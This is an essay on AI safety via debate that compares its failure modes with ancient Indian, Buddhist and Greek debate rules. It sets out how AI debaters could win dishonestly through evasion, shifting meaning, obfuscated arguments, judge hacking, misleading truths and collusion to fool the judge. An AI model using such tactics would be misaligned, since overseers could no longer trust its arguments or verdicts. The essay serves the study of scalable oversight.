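# Debate rules that favour truth over winning, and what they offer AI safety via debate

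## How AI debate works and how it can fail

AI safety via debate is a proposed method for training AI systems on questions that people cannot easily judge. Two AI systems argue before a judge, who may be a person or a weaker AI model, and the judge's verdict serves as their training reward. If the debater with the correct answer tends to win, this training should make the systems more honest. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, introduced the method in *AI safety via debate* (2018).

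In AI debate, as in human debate, a skilled arguer can win without being right. Indian logicians, Greek philosophers, Islamic scholars, Tibetan monks, common-law courts and school debating leagues all wrote rules to deal with this old problem, including fixed roles, penalties for bad moves and qualified judges. Whether those rules would help AI debate depends on how it is meant to work and where it fails.

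### The 2018 game

Irving and colleagues start from the problem of how people can supervise AI. People can teach some tasks, such as labelling photographs, by demonstration. They can judge other tasks even if they can't perform them. Few people could steer a simulated robot through a backflip, for example, but anyone can recognise a good one. Supervision is harder when an answer has a flaw too subtle for the person checking it to notice. A second AI could point out the flaw, but its criticism might also be mistaken, and someone would then have to point that out. A debate lets this exchange continue until it reaches something the judge can decide.

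In AI debate, two debaters see a question and each states an answer, which may be the same. They then take turns making brief statements, up to a limit. A human judge reads the exchange and picks the winner, following an instruction such as to choose the debater who "said the most useful true thing". The game is zero-sum, so one debater's gain is the other's loss. The same model can play both parts, which keeps the two sides equal in skill. After training, the system can give its answer without a debate.

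Suppose the question is where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska. Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer, and the judge leans towards Bob. Alice replies that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that the expedited service takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one side has nothing left to say that would change the judge's mind, which may be well after the judge first felt sure. The debate follows a single line through a huge tree of possible arguments, so nobody lists everything relevant to Alaska and Bali. If both debaters are strong, that line is evidence about the rest of the tree, as one game between two Go masters is evidence about who plays better.

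The expectation that the honest side will win rests on the claim that it is "harder to lie than to refute a lie". A liar has to defend a false statement wherever the opponent attacks, and each new excuse has to fit the facts already established. The honest debater only has to find one place where it doesn't fit. Irving and colleagues tried this informally with people arguing over whether a hidden photograph showed a cat or a dog. If the honest player says that a small rectangle contains the cat's green eye, the liar might call it a blade of grass, but then has to explain why there is no green above or below it. They found lying extremely difficult once the players knew the game. If the same holds in general, both debaters would tell the truth as convincingly as they can at equilibrium, where neither could do better by changing strategy alone. They treated the claim as something to test in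 each setting, and listed human judges' attachment to their prior beliefs among the reasons it might fail.

### What a weak judge could settle in theory

There is also a mathematical argument, from the theory of how hard problems are for computers. Replace the human judge with a program H that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. Working alone, H can settle only fairly easy questions. If an AI may hand it one statement x to check, H can also settle questions whose "yes" answers have a short, checkable proof. Now add an opponent. Alice picks x, Bob picks a reply y, and the right answer is "yes" exactly when some x survives every possible y:

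∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1

Each further statement adds another "there is" or "for every" to the formula. If the number of statements can grow polynomially with the length of the question, the game covers all of PSPACE, the class of yes-or-no questions that a computer could answer with a polynomial amount of memory and unlimited time. One such question is whether the first player wins a turn-limited game of Go under perfect play. Irving and colleagues proved that every problem in PSPACE can be given a polynomial-time judge with which optimal play yields the correct answer.

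Their example of counting prime numbers shows what makes debate powerful. Suppose Alice claims that there are 7 primes from 0 to 15, when there are 6. She must also say how many lie in each half of the range. Because her total is false, at least one of those counts is false too, and Bob names it. Alice then splits that half, and so on.

| Range in dispute | Alice's count | True count |
|---|---|---|
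| 0–15 | 7 | 6 |
| 8–15 | 3 | 2 |
| 12–15 | 2 | 1 |
| 14–15 | 1 | 0 |
| 15 | 1 | 0 |

After four splits, Alice is committed to 15 being prime, and the judge only has to notice that it is 3 × 5, without counting any primes. The same procedure takes 333 splits for all numbers of up to a hundred digits, though no judge could count those primes one by one. If Alice had told the truth at the start, Bob would have had no false half to name.

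Debate can fail when Bob can't find the error. The theorem assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, and in the table Bob always knows which half is wrong. If he knew only that the total was wrong, he would have to guess at each split, with a 1 in 16 chance of guessing right all four times and almost no chance over 333 splits. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano concluded that the original hope was too optimistic, because when debaters have limited computing power, one can essentially trust only conclusions they have enough computing power to verify. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, therefore require a debate protocol to make honesty the best strategy at equilibrium, including for debaters with realistic limits on computation.

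### Six failures

Take one question throughout: can an old road bridge carry a 40-tonne lorry? It cannot. Bob says so, and Alice defends the wrong answer.

Alice's simplest tactic is evasion, which means avoiding a question or objection without conceding it. Suppose Bob asks what load her figures assume for the eastern pier. Alice replies that piers are a well-studied subject and asks why Bob has not mentioned the western one. Several exchanges later, she still has not given the load, and the judge has forgotten that Bob asked for it. Evasion directly undermines the proposal, because the honest side's strength was supposed to come from choosing the point of attack. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues report in *Writeup* that they encountered it repeatedly in OpenAI's trials with human debaters.

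Forcing Alice to commit to a statement helps less if the statement is vague. Suppose she says that the bridge has "a 40-tonne rating". Bob produces last year's inspection, which set a limit of 25 tonnes, and Alice says she meant the designer's rating from 1974. Bob objects that a rating from 1974 proves little about the bridge today, and Alice now says she meant the load that current regulations allow for bridges of that type. This tactic, shifting meaning, involves using an ambiguous term and choosing its sense later to suit the objection. Barnes and colleagues compare it to the motte-and-bailey fallacy, in which a speaker makes a bold claim and retreats to a safer one when challenged.

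An obfuscated argument is harder to deal with, since Alice may answer every question precisely. Suppose she presents a load calculation of 4,000 steps, one of which is wrong. Bob knows that the conclusion is false, perhaps from long experience of similar bridges, but neither he nor Alice can find the wrong step. If the judge checks a step at random, it will almost certainly be correct. Barnes and Christiano give a purer example, in which a debater claims that a very large composite number has no prime factor below some value X and none above it. At least one of these sub-claims must be false, but an opponent who could reliably tell which would be able to factor the number. They did not think this case would trouble a real debate, since a judge can learn that factoring is hard and not hold the opponent's silence against them. They were more worried that long honest arguments can look just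 like long flawed ones. Requiring the critic to find the error or lose then rewards flawed arguments, but letting the critic win by saying "there must be an error somewhere" would defeat honest arguments too. Later work, such as *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), offers protocols that provably avoid the problem under certain conditions.

In judge hacking, a debater wins by exploiting the judge's own errors or biases. If Alice learns in training that a particular judge believes anyone who cites a numbered engineering standard, she will attach a number to every sentence, relevant or not. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, use the term for exploiting people's prior beliefs, intuitions and biases, and their title suggests that much depends on who is judging. One form of judge hacking is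 the spurious objection, a criticism of a point that contains no fault. For example, Bob gives a correct calculation, and Alice calls it "fatally incomplete" because it does not state the strength of gravity. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained debaters at Google DeepMind and came to think that judge hacking is probably the default outcome unless the rules restrict the players.

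Alice could also mislead the judge without saying anything false. She could say that no lorry has ever fallen through the bridge, that it has passed every inspection, and that its steel is the same grade as that of a nearby bridge which carries 60 tonnes. All of this is true, but she leaves out that the council has banned lorries from the bridge since it opened. A misleading truth is a true statement chosen or framed so that the judge draws a false conclusion. *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026) formally defines this as a case where the selected evidence does not establish the target claim, yet the audience accepts the claim after seeing the evidence cut up and arranged.

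Banning false statements therefore only partly helps. In one experiment in *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), a model that had to argue for conspiracy theories using true statements still raised people's belief in them by 4.6 points. The rise was about two-thirds smaller than without the constraint, and a model arguing against the theories lowered belief by 11 points, so the rule did favour the truth. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) argue in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that even when the verdict is correct, the winning debater can steer the judge by choosing which true claims to present, how to frame them and in what order. Bob could deserve to win the bridge debate and still leave the judge with an unfair opinion of the firm that maintains the bridge. In the paper's mathematical model, slants too small to affect the outcome can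 add up over many rounds.

The last failure, collusion, needs both debaters. Suppose Alice and Bob both want the council to lift its ban on lorries crossing the bridge. Bob raises two trivial objections about the paintwork, concedes them both, and the judge approves the bridge after what looked like a real contest. The main protection is the zero-sum reward, since a debater who deliberately loses gives up reward. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both sides when both seem honest, but saw that this would let the debaters agree on a consistent pair of lies. Even the zero-sum reward protects only against debaters who care about it. Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in a post on *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, accept that systems which are already somewhat misaligned could easily collude to fool the judge. They propose starting debate training early, with models that do not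 yet collude. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025), a review of alignment methods, counts collusion as a clear failure mode of debate.

### The honest side's advantage

A debate rule favours truth if it increases the honest side's advantage, which is how much more often a debater arguing for the correct answer wins than an equally skilled debater arguing for a wrong one. Suppose honest debaters win 70 of 100 debates against equally skilled dishonest opponents, who win the other 30. The honest side's advantage is 40 percentage points. A rule that raises its wins from 70 to 80 increases the advantage to 60 points. Another rule might give both sides more time to polish their speeches. If the judge finds every debater more persuasive but honest debaters still win 70 debates, the rule hasn't made the correct answer more likely to win.

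In a contest between two opposed sides, the honest side's win rate is enough to work out the advantage. This is not so in consultancy, the usual experimental baseline, where a single AI argues for one answer and has no opponent. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, give the example of a judge who believes a truthful AI with probability 0.8 and a lying one with probability 0.6. These do not add up to 1, because they belong to two separate conversations. Their measure, the agent score difference, is the difference of the logarithms:

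log 0.8 − log 0.6 ≈ 0.29

If the AI became more persuasive and the two figures rose to 0.95 and 0.9, honest answers would do better than before, but the difference would shrink to about 0.05, so the AI would have less reason to be honest. The judge's accuracy can also mislead. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues imagine a judge who believes whatever the AI says. Current models mostly choose correct answers to easy questions, so this judge would score very well but offer no protection against a model that lied.

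The 2018 paper includes an early measurement of the effect of a single rule. Two programs debated which handwritten digit a picture showed, before a judge program that saw only six pixels, which the debaters took turns to reveal. Neither could fake a pixel, so the liar could mislead the judge only by choosing which real pixels to show. The honest side won 74.4% of games when the liar could win by getting the judge to pick any wrong digit, and 88.9% when the liar had to name one false digit at the start and stick to it. This commitment rule raised the honest side's lead over the liar from about 49 percentage points to about 78. The experiment was a toy game with a fixed judge, and real questions rarely have answers as definite as a digit, but the older traditions rely heavily on rules of this kind.

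### Four questions about any set of rules

We can compare rules written for monks, barristers and language models by asking the same four questions of each set: what each side must do, what the rules forbid and the penalty for breaking them, who judges, and how the contest ends.

In the 2018 game, each debater must state an answer, and the two then take turns making short statements. The rules forbid almost nothing except exceeding the length limit, but if a debater exposes misleading behaviour by the opponent, the judge may punish it by ruling against the opponent. The judge is a human, or a model trained to predict human verdicts, and needs no particular qualification. The debate ends when the debaters have used all their statements or one side gives up.

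## Indian debate and its list of points of defeat

The Nyāya-sūtra, the founding text of the Nyāya school of logic, contains the most systematic of the early Indian rulebooks for debate. Tradition credits the text to a sage named Gautama, and Paudel's *Vāda Discussion as a Rhetorical Practice* dates it to between 200 BC and AD 150. Its aphorisms are terse, and members of the school explained them in commentaries over the following centuries. To deal with unscrupulous arguers, the text separates debates aimed at truth from debates aimed at victory, and it lists 22 points of defeat, which are faults that can make a debater lose.

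### Three kinds of debate

In discussion (vāda), two people take opposite positions in order to find out which is true. Each supports one position and attacks the other with evidence and reasoning. Disputation (jalpa) has the same two sides, but they want to win and may use tricks as well as reasons. The third kind, vitaṇḍā, is an attack without a thesis, in which one side criticises the other's position and defends none of its own. Keating (2021), in *The Pragma-Dialectics of Dispassionate Discourse*, compares the three along these lines:

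| | Discussion (vāda) | Disputation (jalpa) | Attack without a thesis (vitaṇḍā) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First side | Claims p | Claims p | Claims p |
| Second side | Claims not-p | Claims not-p | Criticises p |
| Permitted means | Rational | Rational and irrational | Rational and irrational |

Jayanta Bhaṭṭa, a ninth-century Nyāya philosopher from Kashmir, thought that anyone who attacks p thereby implies not-p. The attacker in vitaṇḍā still has the easier job, because nobody can demand support for a position the attacker never stated. At least one early Nyāya philosopher, Sānātani, accepted that people could debate in this one-sided way and still be looking for the truth.

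Discussion also has a required form. Each side has to present its argument in five steps, which Vidyabhusana (1913), in *The Nyaya Sutras of Gotama*, illustrates with a burning hill:

1. Proposition: this hill is on fire.
2. Reason: because it is smoky.
3. Example: whatever is smoky is on fire, as a kitchen is.
4. Application: so is this hill.
5. Conclusion: therefore this hill is on fire.

In the third step, the speaker must state the general rule that connects the reason to the conclusion. An opponent can then dispute the rule, or accept it and say that the supposed smoke is only vapour.

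### Quibbles and misleading objections

Disputation and vitaṇḍā permit two tricks that discussion bans. One is the quibble (chala), which attacks a meaning the speaker did not intend. In the standard example, someone says that a boy has a *nava* blanket, meaning a new one. *Nava* can also mean nine, so the quibbler objects that the boy has only one blanket. Other quibbles take a remark about one person as a remark about a whole class, or take a metaphor literally. When a speaker says "the scaffolds cry out", meaning the people standing on them, the quibbler replies that scaffolds are lifeless. A quibbler changes the sense of somebody else's words, whereas the speakers who shifted meaning in OpenAI's debates changed the sense of their own. According to Keating, a quibble is a fault even when the misunderstanding is sincere.

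A misleading objection (jāti) rests on a superficial likeness or difference. Suppose one debater argues that the soul is inactive because it is present everywhere, like ether, the substance that was thought to fill space. The opponent replies that the soul is also like a pot, since other things can be joined to it, and asks why it should not therefore be active. The first argument rests on a general rule that whatever is present everywhere is inactive, but the reply has no general rule linking being joined to other things with being active. The Nyāya-sūtra lists 24 kinds of misleading objection. Quibbles were undoubtedly tricks, but Prets (2001) asks whether misleading objections also count as tricks in the earliest texts, or as a legitimate way to refute an argument.

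Neither device automatically loses a disputation. The other side has to expose it, and the commentaries explain how.

### The 22 points of defeat

The Nyāya-sūtra says that a point of defeat arises when a debater misunderstands something or fails to understand it at all. The specific faults then follow in a list. Srinivasan, in a post on a question-and-answer site about Hinduism, gives all 22 in English with their definitions. They fall roughly into six groups:

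| What goes wrong | Points of defeat |
|---|---|
| The debater's case changes or collapses | Granting that one's own example has the property of the opponent's counter-example; shifting the thesis; giving a reason that contradicts it; disowning it; shifting the reason |
| The speech is irrelevant or hard to follow | Irrelevance; meaningless sounds; a statement nobody understands after three repetitions; incoherence; steps in the wrong order |
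| The argument is too short or too long | A missing step; superfluous reasons or examples; repetition |
| The debater fails to respond | Inability to restate the opponent's point; incomprehension; having no answer; evasion |
| The debater mishandles a fault | Answering a charge with the same charge; missing a fault; censuring what is faultless |
| The reasoning is unsound | Contradicting a doctrine one has adopted; fallacious reasons |

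The first group holds debaters to what they have said. In one of Vidyabhusana's examples, a man claims that fire is not hot, and his opponent answers that anyone can feel that it is. The man then tells the assembly that he never said fire was not hot, which is called disowning the thesis. If this carried no penalty, a debater could make a bold claim and deny it if it was refuted. The digit experiment in the 2018 AI paper tested a similar commitment rule.

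The last entry covers faults of logic, namely five kinds of fallacious reason. One of them, the erratic reason, supports opposite conclusions equally well. A debater might say that sound is eternal because it is intangible, as atoms are. But the intellect is also intangible and is not eternal, so being intangible does not prove that sound is eternal. The rules also penalise answering a charge with the same charge. Deccan Herald's *The argumentative Indian is not a myth* gives an everyday example: under this rule, people who reply to an accusation of theft by calling the accuser a thief have admitted the theft.

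### Rules of conduct

Seven of the 22 points of defeat concern how debaters treat one another and the audience. Each definition identifies the offender, but only two mention the audience's part in the decision. For the other five, we have to infer from the rule who could apply it.

A speaker gets three attempts to make an unclear statement understood, and is at fault if neither the opponent nor the audience understands it by then. An opponent therefore gains nothing by pretending to be confused if the audience has understood. The rule also stops a speaker from winning by being obscure. It can be unfair to someone whose correct argument is too hard for the listeners, though three attempts give that person some chance to simplify it.

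Under the matching rule for listeners, a debater is at fault if they cannot restate a statement that has been made three times and that the audience has understood. The audience's understanding again determines who is at fault. Having to restate the opponent's point accurately makes it harder to answer an easier point instead. Keating takes the rule to suggest that restating the other side's position was a normal part of debate.

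A debater who gives a second reason or an extra example commits a fault, even if it is true, because five steps are enough for a proof. An opponent or judge can detect this fault by counting, without knowing the subject. The rule is valuable because it prevents a debater from overwhelming the opponent with weak arguments, but it also excludes independent confirmation. For example, a physician with two separate grounds for a diagnosis would have to pick one.

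A speaker is also at fault for repeating a point, whether in the same words or different ones, or for spelling out what they have already implied. The rule exempts restatement that serves a purpose, since otherwise the fifth step of every argument, which restates the first, would break it. The opponent or the judges can usually check for repetition by comparing the two statements, but deciding what was already implied takes more judgement.

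Evasion has a narrower meaning here than in AI debate. It means breaking off the debate on the pretext of having other business, and the debater who leaves is penalised. Debaters who stay but dodge the question commit a different fault, such as irrelevance or having no answer. The definition doesn't say who must decide whether the other business is genuine, but it could hardly be the debater who leaves.

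A debater who fails to raise an opponent's point of defeat becomes liable to defeat instead. This gives both sides a reason to listen closely, but it also rewards bluffing. Keating points out that a debater in a disputation could commit faults deliberately and hope not to be caught. The debater at fault can hardly claim the victory, since that would mean admitting the fault, so in practice the assembly would have to notice what both debaters had passed over.

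The opposite mistake is to censure something faultless, and the penalty falls on the objector. The AI debate literature would call this a spurious objection. A debater who never objects risks missing a real fault, while objecting to everything eventually means censuring something sound, so the best policy under the two rules is to object only where there is a fault. That holds only if the judges can tell real faults from alleged ones. Otherwise, a confident false accusation may succeed, and the person accused may look guilty of both the fault and a poor defence.

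### Faults in a search for truth

Nyāya authors kept some points of defeat even for discussion, whose participants only want the truth. The definition of discussion requires the five-step argument, so leaving out a step or adding superfluous reasons is still a fault. Fallacious reasons are also ruled out, because they cannot establish anything.

The definition also says that a discussion must not contradict settled claims, and the commentators disagreed about what that excludes. Vātsyāyana, the earliest commentator whose work survives, took it to exclude a reason that contradicts the debater's own thesis, as when someone argues that a pot was produced because it is eternal. Uddyotakara, a later commentator, connected the requirement with the broader fault of contradicting a doctrine one has adopted, but Jayanta sided with Vātsyāyana.

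Jayanta also held that, for the rest of the list, debaters in a discussion should use against each other only the points of defeat that bear on the argument itself. Someone who briefly cannot answer has not been shown to be wrong, and so has not lost. Keating adds that failing to restate the opponent's point would not end a discussion either. On the same principle, an unclear statement would need restating and an unfounded accusation would need correcting. Jayanta still wanted participants to point out accidental errors, because otherwise the conclusion would not be fully justified. He seems to have thought that a discussion should end in defeat only when a debater abandons the thesis.

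Otherwise, according to Uddyotakara, the debate ends when one participant becomes certain about the matter. This certainty is not infallible, and a new opponent can reopen the question. Jayanta noticed that two people may also begin with no doubts and acquire them halfway through, because the other side's reasons are better than they expected.

Scholars disagree about how competitive such a discussion could be. Hugh Nicholson argues that it was modelled on a lesson between teacher and student, and that the points of defeat come from an older manual for hostile contests. In his view, the compilers of the Nyāya-sūtra absorbed that manual. Keating replies that opponents can compete hard and still reach the truth, as long as both accept rational rules. Jayanta's satirical play *Much Ado about Religion* presents a debate between a Buddhist monk and a student from a rival school as a discussion,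 although the two are adversaries with an audience watching.

### The assembly and the judges

Sudo (2021) notes that the Sanskrit literature has technical terms for the proponent, the opponent and the judges. Vidyabhusana explains in his commentary that the judges matter because two debaters may remain entirely convinced of their own positions while "the umpire and the audience are thrown into doubt", and the debate has to resolve this doubt. Later Nyāya authors describe a formal contest as having four parts, usually understood as the two debaters, the assessors and a president.

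The assessors' main qualification was learning. In the Caraka-saṃhitā, a medical compendium that Sudo dates to the third century BC, a debater is defeated when a learned assembly does not understand the argument, according to *Philosophy of Charaka-samhita*. The compendium also gives frank advice on what to do when the assembly is not learned.

The Caraka-saṃhitā recommends debate to physicians as a source of knowledge, skill in speaking and fame. It suggests that a teacher who passes on secrets slowly to an obedient pupil may blurt them all out in the excitement of trying to win. It divides debates into friendly and hostile. In a friendly debate, according to the philosopher B. K. Matilal's summary, quoted by Paudel, nobody should fear defeat, gloat over victory or cling to a one-sided view.

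A debater entering a hostile debate first considers whether the opponent is superior, equal or inferior, and then whether the assembly is learned or ignorant, and friendly, neutral or prejudiced. The relevant passage, which Sasaki translates in *Dharmakīrti’s Vādanyāya and the History of Conceptions of Debate in Indian Logic*, advises a physician not to enter a hostile debate with anyone before a prejudiced assembly. Before an ignorant assembly that is friendly or neutral, the physician may debate an opponent who has little learning and no reputation. The physician should speak in long, tangled sentences full of scripture, mock the opponent, make gestures to the assembly and leave no opening for a reply. If the opponent still issues a challenge, the physician should say something like "You should learn for another year". Once people call the opponent defeated, they will keep doing so. Some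 authorities would use the same methods against a superior opponent, but the compendium says that the wise do not recommend it.

This amounts to teaching judge hacking, and it exposes a weakness in the rule about unintelligible statements, which relies on the audience to notice that it hasn't understood. An ignorant audience may be impressed by scripture it can't follow, and if it believes it has understood, the opponent who can't restate the point is at fault.

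### Tricks in defence of truth

The Nyāya-sūtra justifies hostile debate on the grounds that disputation and vitaṇḍā protect the knowledge of truth, just as thorny branches protect sprouting seeds. Vātsyāyana accepted that people who debate this way want to win and are not then trying to learn the truth. He said their purpose was to defend knowledge, never to gain profit, honour or reputation.

The Nyāya-sūtra compares hostile debates, with their quibbles and misleading objections, to protective thorns. This comparison may have come from Buddhists. The *Upāyahṛdaya*, an early Buddhist treatise on debate that survives in Chinese, likens itself to the thorns that a grower plants around mango trees. Here the thorns stand for instruction in recognising good and bad arguments, so that clever talkers cannot deceive people. Its author explicitly denies writing for the sake of victory.

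Vācaspati Miśra, a later Nyāya commentator, made the best case for using tricks in debate. He imagined a conceited or greedy opponent who uses fallacious arguments to attack the Vedas, the scriptures that Nyāya accepted, in front of powerful people. *For the Indian philosopher Vācaspati Miśra, the only debates worth having aim at truth* explains that such people had power over large populations, and that in India the setting was the royal court. The defender of the truth cannot think of the proper objection in time. This failure is poor evidence that the defender's belief is false, but the court may treat it as proof, and many people may suffer from its mistake. A trick that holds off the opponent gives the defender time to find the real answer.

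Bhāsarvajña, another Nyāya author, added that people who seek liberation should normally avoid contests for victory. Even someone with no desire to win may have to enter one if provoked, to protect pupils whose understanding is only beginning to grow. He likened these contests to thorns, without which savage animals such as Buddhists would eat the sprout of that understanding.

Dharmakīrti, a Buddhist philosopher usually dated to the sixth or seventh century, rejected the whole defence in his treatise on debate, the *Vādanyāya*. If protecting the truth justifies quibbles, he argued, it should also justify scratching or slapping opponents, attacking them with weapons or setting them on fire. He also argued that only a proof, or the refutation of a false proof, can establish the truth, so upsetting an opponent with nonsense does nothing to settle the question. This second argument applies even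 if, as his opponents would presumably reply, quibbles do less harm than weapons.

Dharmakīrti proposed replacing the contest for victory with a "debate of well-educated people", whose purpose is to benefit others. A debater states a correct proof or points out a real fault in front of witnesses. An opponent who wants the truth will see the point, and if the opponent doesn't want it, the bystanders will at least not be misled. A trick might silence the opponent, but it would give the bystanders no reason for what they now believed.

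Much therefore depends on whether the bystanders can follow a proof. Dharmakīrti's method protects those who can, but Vācaspati was worried about a court that might not. Even so, defenders of the thorn argument did not resolve the difficulty that each school was sure its own doctrine was the seedling. Bhāsarvajña wanted thorns to keep Buddhists out, while the *Upāyahṛdaya* recommends them to protect the Buddha's teaching from non-Buddhists. In practice, a rule that allows tricks in defence of the truth allows them to everyone who feels certain, so it gives the honest side no advantage unless honest debaters are also better at tricks.

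### Dharmakīrti's two faults

Dharmakīrti also replaced the Nyāya school's 22 points of defeat with two. The proponent loses by saying something that is not part of a proof, and the opponent loses by failing to point out a real flaw in the proponent's argument. Tibetan monastic debate, which descends from his work, kept its emphasis on exact argument.

Read on its own, Dharmakīrti's opening verse seems to say that a side loses if it commits the fault defined for it. Sasaki shows that the rest of the treatise doesn't follow this rule. Dharmakīrti had redefined victory so that a proponent wins by explaining the truth to others, and an opponent wins by pointing out a real fault and so removing a misunderstanding. Suppose that the proponent gives a correct proof and the opponent objects to a flaw that isn't there. If the proponent shows that the objection is mistaken, they have explained the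 truth and win. If they don't, nobody wins, even though the proof was correct, because the proponent hasn't cleared up the opponent's misunderstanding and the opponent hasn't pointed out a real fault.

Under the Nyāya list, both debaters in the same exchange are at fault. The opponent has censured what is faultless, and the proponent has missed that fault. The list doesn't specify which of them should lose. Dharmakīrti's rule at least gives a clear result, and it doesn't count one debater's lapse as evidence for the other's thesis. Its greatest strength is that a debater can no longer win merely because the opponent stumbled over a restatement or left early.

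Jayanta defended the longer list. According to Shah's *Indian Logic Part 03*, he replied that its 22 faults had always been meant as examples. He added that Dharmakīrti's two faults, properly interpreted, repeated the two parts of the general Nyāya definition, misunderstanding and failing to understand. If Jayanta was right, the two schools disagreed more about whether to spell the faults out than about what counts as a fault.

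Spelling out the points of defeat, however, makes debates easier to judge. People who cannot tell whether sound is eternal can still notice that a debater has given two reasons, disowned a thesis or failed to repeat a point. Dharmakīrti's rule favours truth more than the list does, but it requires judges who can distinguish a real flaw from an imaginary one.

His criticism seems to have influenced later Nyāya authors. Sasaki is fairly certain that Bhāsarvajña took from him the idea of debating for the benefit of others and the rejection of victory as a goal, while still defending the thorns. Vācaspati may have done the same, but editions of his text differ at the crucial phrase.

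### Whether real contests followed the manuals

Nobody knows how closely actual debaters kept to these rules. Accounts of public exchanges go back to around the fifth century BC, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic in Classical Indian Philosophy* reports that Alberto Todeschini, a scholar of the points of defeat, does not consider these early exchanges debates in the usual sense. Prets (2003) contrasts the theoretical rules, which survive more or less in full, with the worked examples in the manuals, which illustrate single proofs, quibbles and rejoinders. An example of a quibble about blankets explains the definition, but we can't learn from it how often judges enforced the rule or whether a debater who objected to the quibble won.

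Literary debates such as the one in Jayanta's play add some detail about how debaters answered each other, but the play is a satire and may not show a typical contest. Many of the other surviving examples are religious dialogues between a teacher and a student, in which the author has decided beforehand who is right. The manuals record what their authors thought should make a debater lose. No one has enough recorded verdicts to measure whether these rules made honest debaters win more often.

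## Greek dialectic and medieval disputation

In the question-and-answer contests of ancient Greece, one person defended a thesis while another asked questions, trying to draw a contradiction out of the answers. Contradicting oneself was the main way to lose, whereas a Nyāya debater could lose by leaving early or repeating a point. The eighth book of Aristotle's *Topics*, a handbook of argument from the fourth century BC, explains how both sides should play. Medieval university logicians later turned a similar exchange into a game with exact rules.

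### Questioner and respondent

The questioner may ask only yes-or-no questions. Suppose the respondent's thesis is that no pleasure is bad. The questioner asks whether whatever makes people worse is bad, then whether some pleasures make people worse, and the respondent says yes to both. It follows that some pleasures are bad, which contradicts the thesis. Castelnérac and Marion (2013), in *Antilogic*, describe the respondent's answers as a scoreboard from which the questioner tries to infer an impossibility. The questioner, like the attacker in vitaṇḍā, has no position to defend, but may argue only from what the respondent has granted.

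Aristotle says the respondent's job is to make it clear that any absurdity comes from the thesis and not from the person defending it. He treats choosing a wrong thesis and defending a thesis badly as separate mistakes, so a respondent can lose with a true thesis. The respondent doesn't have to believe the thesis. Aristotle mentions people who speak for Heraclitus, who held that good and evil are the same. They refuse to admit that contraries can't belong to the same thing at once, because Heraclitus would have refused. An AI debater assigned the wrong answer has much the same task.

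A question such as "What is man?" is not allowed, because nobody can answer it with yes or no. The questioner has to suggest an answer and ask whether the respondent accepts it. If the respondent rejects every meaning the questioner suggests for "the good", Aristotle thinks it may be fair to ask how many meanings the term has.

Respondents also need to know which premises they may refuse. Aristotle inherited no rules about this for discussions held in a spirit of inquiry, so he proposed his own. An argument should start from premises that people accept more readily than its conclusion. If the thesis is unpopular, the questioner is arguing for a popular conclusion, and the respondent may refuse any premise less widely accepted than that conclusion. If the thesis is popular, the questioner has the harder task, and the respondent should grant more. Both rules depend on what people believe, so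 a widespread error can enter the argument as a legitimate premise.

### Ambiguous questions

A respondent who doesn't understand a question may always say so. If the right answer is yes in one sense of the question and no in another, Aristotle tells the respondent to point this out and give both answers. His companion work on fallacies, the *Sophistical Refutations* (in English at the Internet Classics Archive), includes the question of whether "speaking of the silent" is possible. The respondent should reply that people can speak about someone who is silent, but that a silent person can't be speaking.

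If the respondent says yes to an ambiguous question and separates its senses only when the argument turns out badly, nobody can tell whether they noticed the ambiguity at the start. Aristotle still allows a late correction from someone who had only one sense in mind, so a respondent who noticed both can pretend they didn't. In the *Sophistical Refutations*, he adds that an unresolved ambiguity can hide a genuine refutation as easily as it can create a false one. He had noticed that respondents often kept quiet about double meanings because they faced so many and didn't want to seem obstructive, and he told them not to hesitate to point them out.

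The protection also works against the questioner. King (2021) argues in *Adversarial argumentation and common ground in Aristotle’s Sophistical Refutations* that later moves rest on what the respondent meant by agreeing. A questioner who takes a "yes" in some other sense is therefore cheating, much like a Nyāya quibbler.

The rule would have helped Bob in the bridge debate. He could have asked Alice at the start whether her "40-tonne rating" was the designer's or the inspector's, and she would have had to pick one. But the *Sophistical Refutations* also advises respondents who face a dishonest questioner, and some of that advice would have helped Alice. It recommends changing the terminology when opinion on a subject is divided, because the change makes the position irrefutable and nobody will suspect a trick.

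### Generalisations and counterexamples

Questioners often need a general premise, which they support with examples. Suppose the respondent agrees that the trained pilot is the best pilot, and likewise for the doctor and the cobbler. The questioner then asks whether trained people are always best at their trade, and the respondent must either agree or name an exception. Aristotle calls it "ill-temper" to block the argument without a counterexample. He gives less weight to a clever argument against the generalisation. He points out that Zeno's arguments that nothing can move are hard to answer, but that this is no reason to stop saying that things move.

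Aristotle places duties on the questioner too. The questioner has to give examples of a general claim before demanding an exception to it, and should narrow the claim if the exception is genuine. For example, the questioner might claim that anyone who has lost their knowledge of a thing has forgotten it. The respondent might object that the knowledge can also be lost because the thing has changed. The questioner then limits the claim to people who lose their knowledge of a thing that has stayed the same.

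Two kinds of exception to a rule don't count. The respondent can't use the case under dispute, because then anyone could accept a rule everywhere except where it went against their position. The disputed case is allowed if it is the only one of its kind, as two is the only even prime number. The exception also can't depend on a different sense of a word. If the questioner says that nobody can have a foot other than their own, the respondent can't reply that a cook may have one in the kitchen.

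Marion and Rückert (2016), in *Aristotle on Universal Quantification*, interpret this rule through dialogical logic, a modern theory that explains words such as "every" by how people may attack and defend statements containing them. Someone who says that every A is B has to defend it for whichever A the opponent picks. In Marion and Okada's description, the players then debate whether the supposed counterexample is one. The rule therefore replaces a dispute about a whole class with one about a single member, which is usually easier to judge. The prime-counting debate gained its power similarly, by moving from a total to a single number.

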